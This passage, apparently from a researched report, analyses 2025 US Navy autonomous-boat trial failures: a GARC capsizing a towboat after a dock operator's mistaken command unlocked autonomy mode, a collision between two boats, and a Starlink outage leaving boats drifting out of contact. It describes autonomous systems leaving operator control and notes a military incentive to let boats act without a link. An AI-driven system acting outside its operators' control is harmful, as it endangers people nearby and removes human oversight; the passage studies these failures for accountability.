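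Investigators found that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a command that disabled the lock keeping the GARC out of autonomy mode. Engineers then added a physical button to block such commands and made the boats display their mode more prominently. L3Harris, whose software the GARC was running, said the operator wasn't its employee.

The towboat capsized partly because the GARC's software followed a rule in a situation its developers hadn't planned for. Keeping 80 metres away from other objects is a good way to prevent collisions unless the boat is tied to one of them. The rule doesn't explain why the GARC then turned round and advanced on the capsized towboat at speed. Manson writes that the reasons "remain unclear".

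It is also unclear what turned the autonomy mode on, since disabling a lock only allows it to be turned on. A Navy spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the boat had "received an inadvertent command that turned the engine on", which may describe the same mistake in simplified form or refer to a second command. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both this accident and a collision the next month resulted from software failures combined with human error. The failures included communication breakdowns between the boats' systems and the separate software that controlled them.

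In the July collision, one boat stalled off the California coast. While officials tried to fix the software, another boat ran into its side, flew over the deck and landed back in the water. One boat was made by BlackSea and the other by its rival Saronic. At least two things went wrong, because one boat stalled and the other failed to avoid it, though a stalled boat is an ordinary hazard at sea. Reuters reported that the Pentagon then paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product.

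*Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon's growing reliance on SpaceX* (Jeans, 2026) reports that in August a worldwide failure of the Starlink satellite network cut off two dozen of the boats from their operators and left them drifting off California for almost an hour. Navy documents described several such disruptions. Stopping was fairly safe in a test, but stationary boats would be easy targets in a war. A navy therefore has a reason to let them carry on without a link, as Russia has apparently done with the V2U.

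None of these boats attacked anything, so none of the incidents was an unintended engagement. They fit the other definitions:

| Trial in 2025 | Definition of "unsafe" it fits | Record that would settle whether a bug was the cause |
|---|---|---|
| May: boats idle | Malfunction, unless the boats were right to reject the inputs | The rejected inputs, and the rules for accepting them |
| June: towboat capsizes | Loss of operator control, and possibly malfunction | Every command from the dock, with times, and the boat's changes of mode |
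| July: collision | Malfunction | The moving boat's sensor data, its instructions for avoiding obstacles, and any order to stop |
| August: satellite outage | Loss of operator control (link fails) | The specification for what a boat should do without a link |

The Navy and its contractors should have most of these records, which makes the trials unusual among the cases since 2020. The records could show that the June accident required both the dock operator's mistake and a bug in the narrow sense. If the specification allowed a remote command to unlock a boat under tow, the boat behaved as specified until it turned back. The physical button corrects that weakness, but it wouldn't correct whatever made the boat turn.

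Manson writes that Replicator's creators were not yet comfortable putting live ammunition on an unmanned vessel. In June 2026 the GAO, the audit agency that investigated the Patriot failure at Dhahran, released a public version of a classified 2025 report on the Navy's autonomous systems. *US Navy must improve process for developing autonomous systems, watchdog says* (Ceder, 2026) covers its findings. The next month the Navy confirmed its first live-fire training exercise with a GARC (Barrett, 2026, *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise*). It is hard to know whether any trials have failed in 2026, because such news can be slow to come out. The effect of the August 2025 Starlink outage on the Navy's boats didn't become public until the following April.
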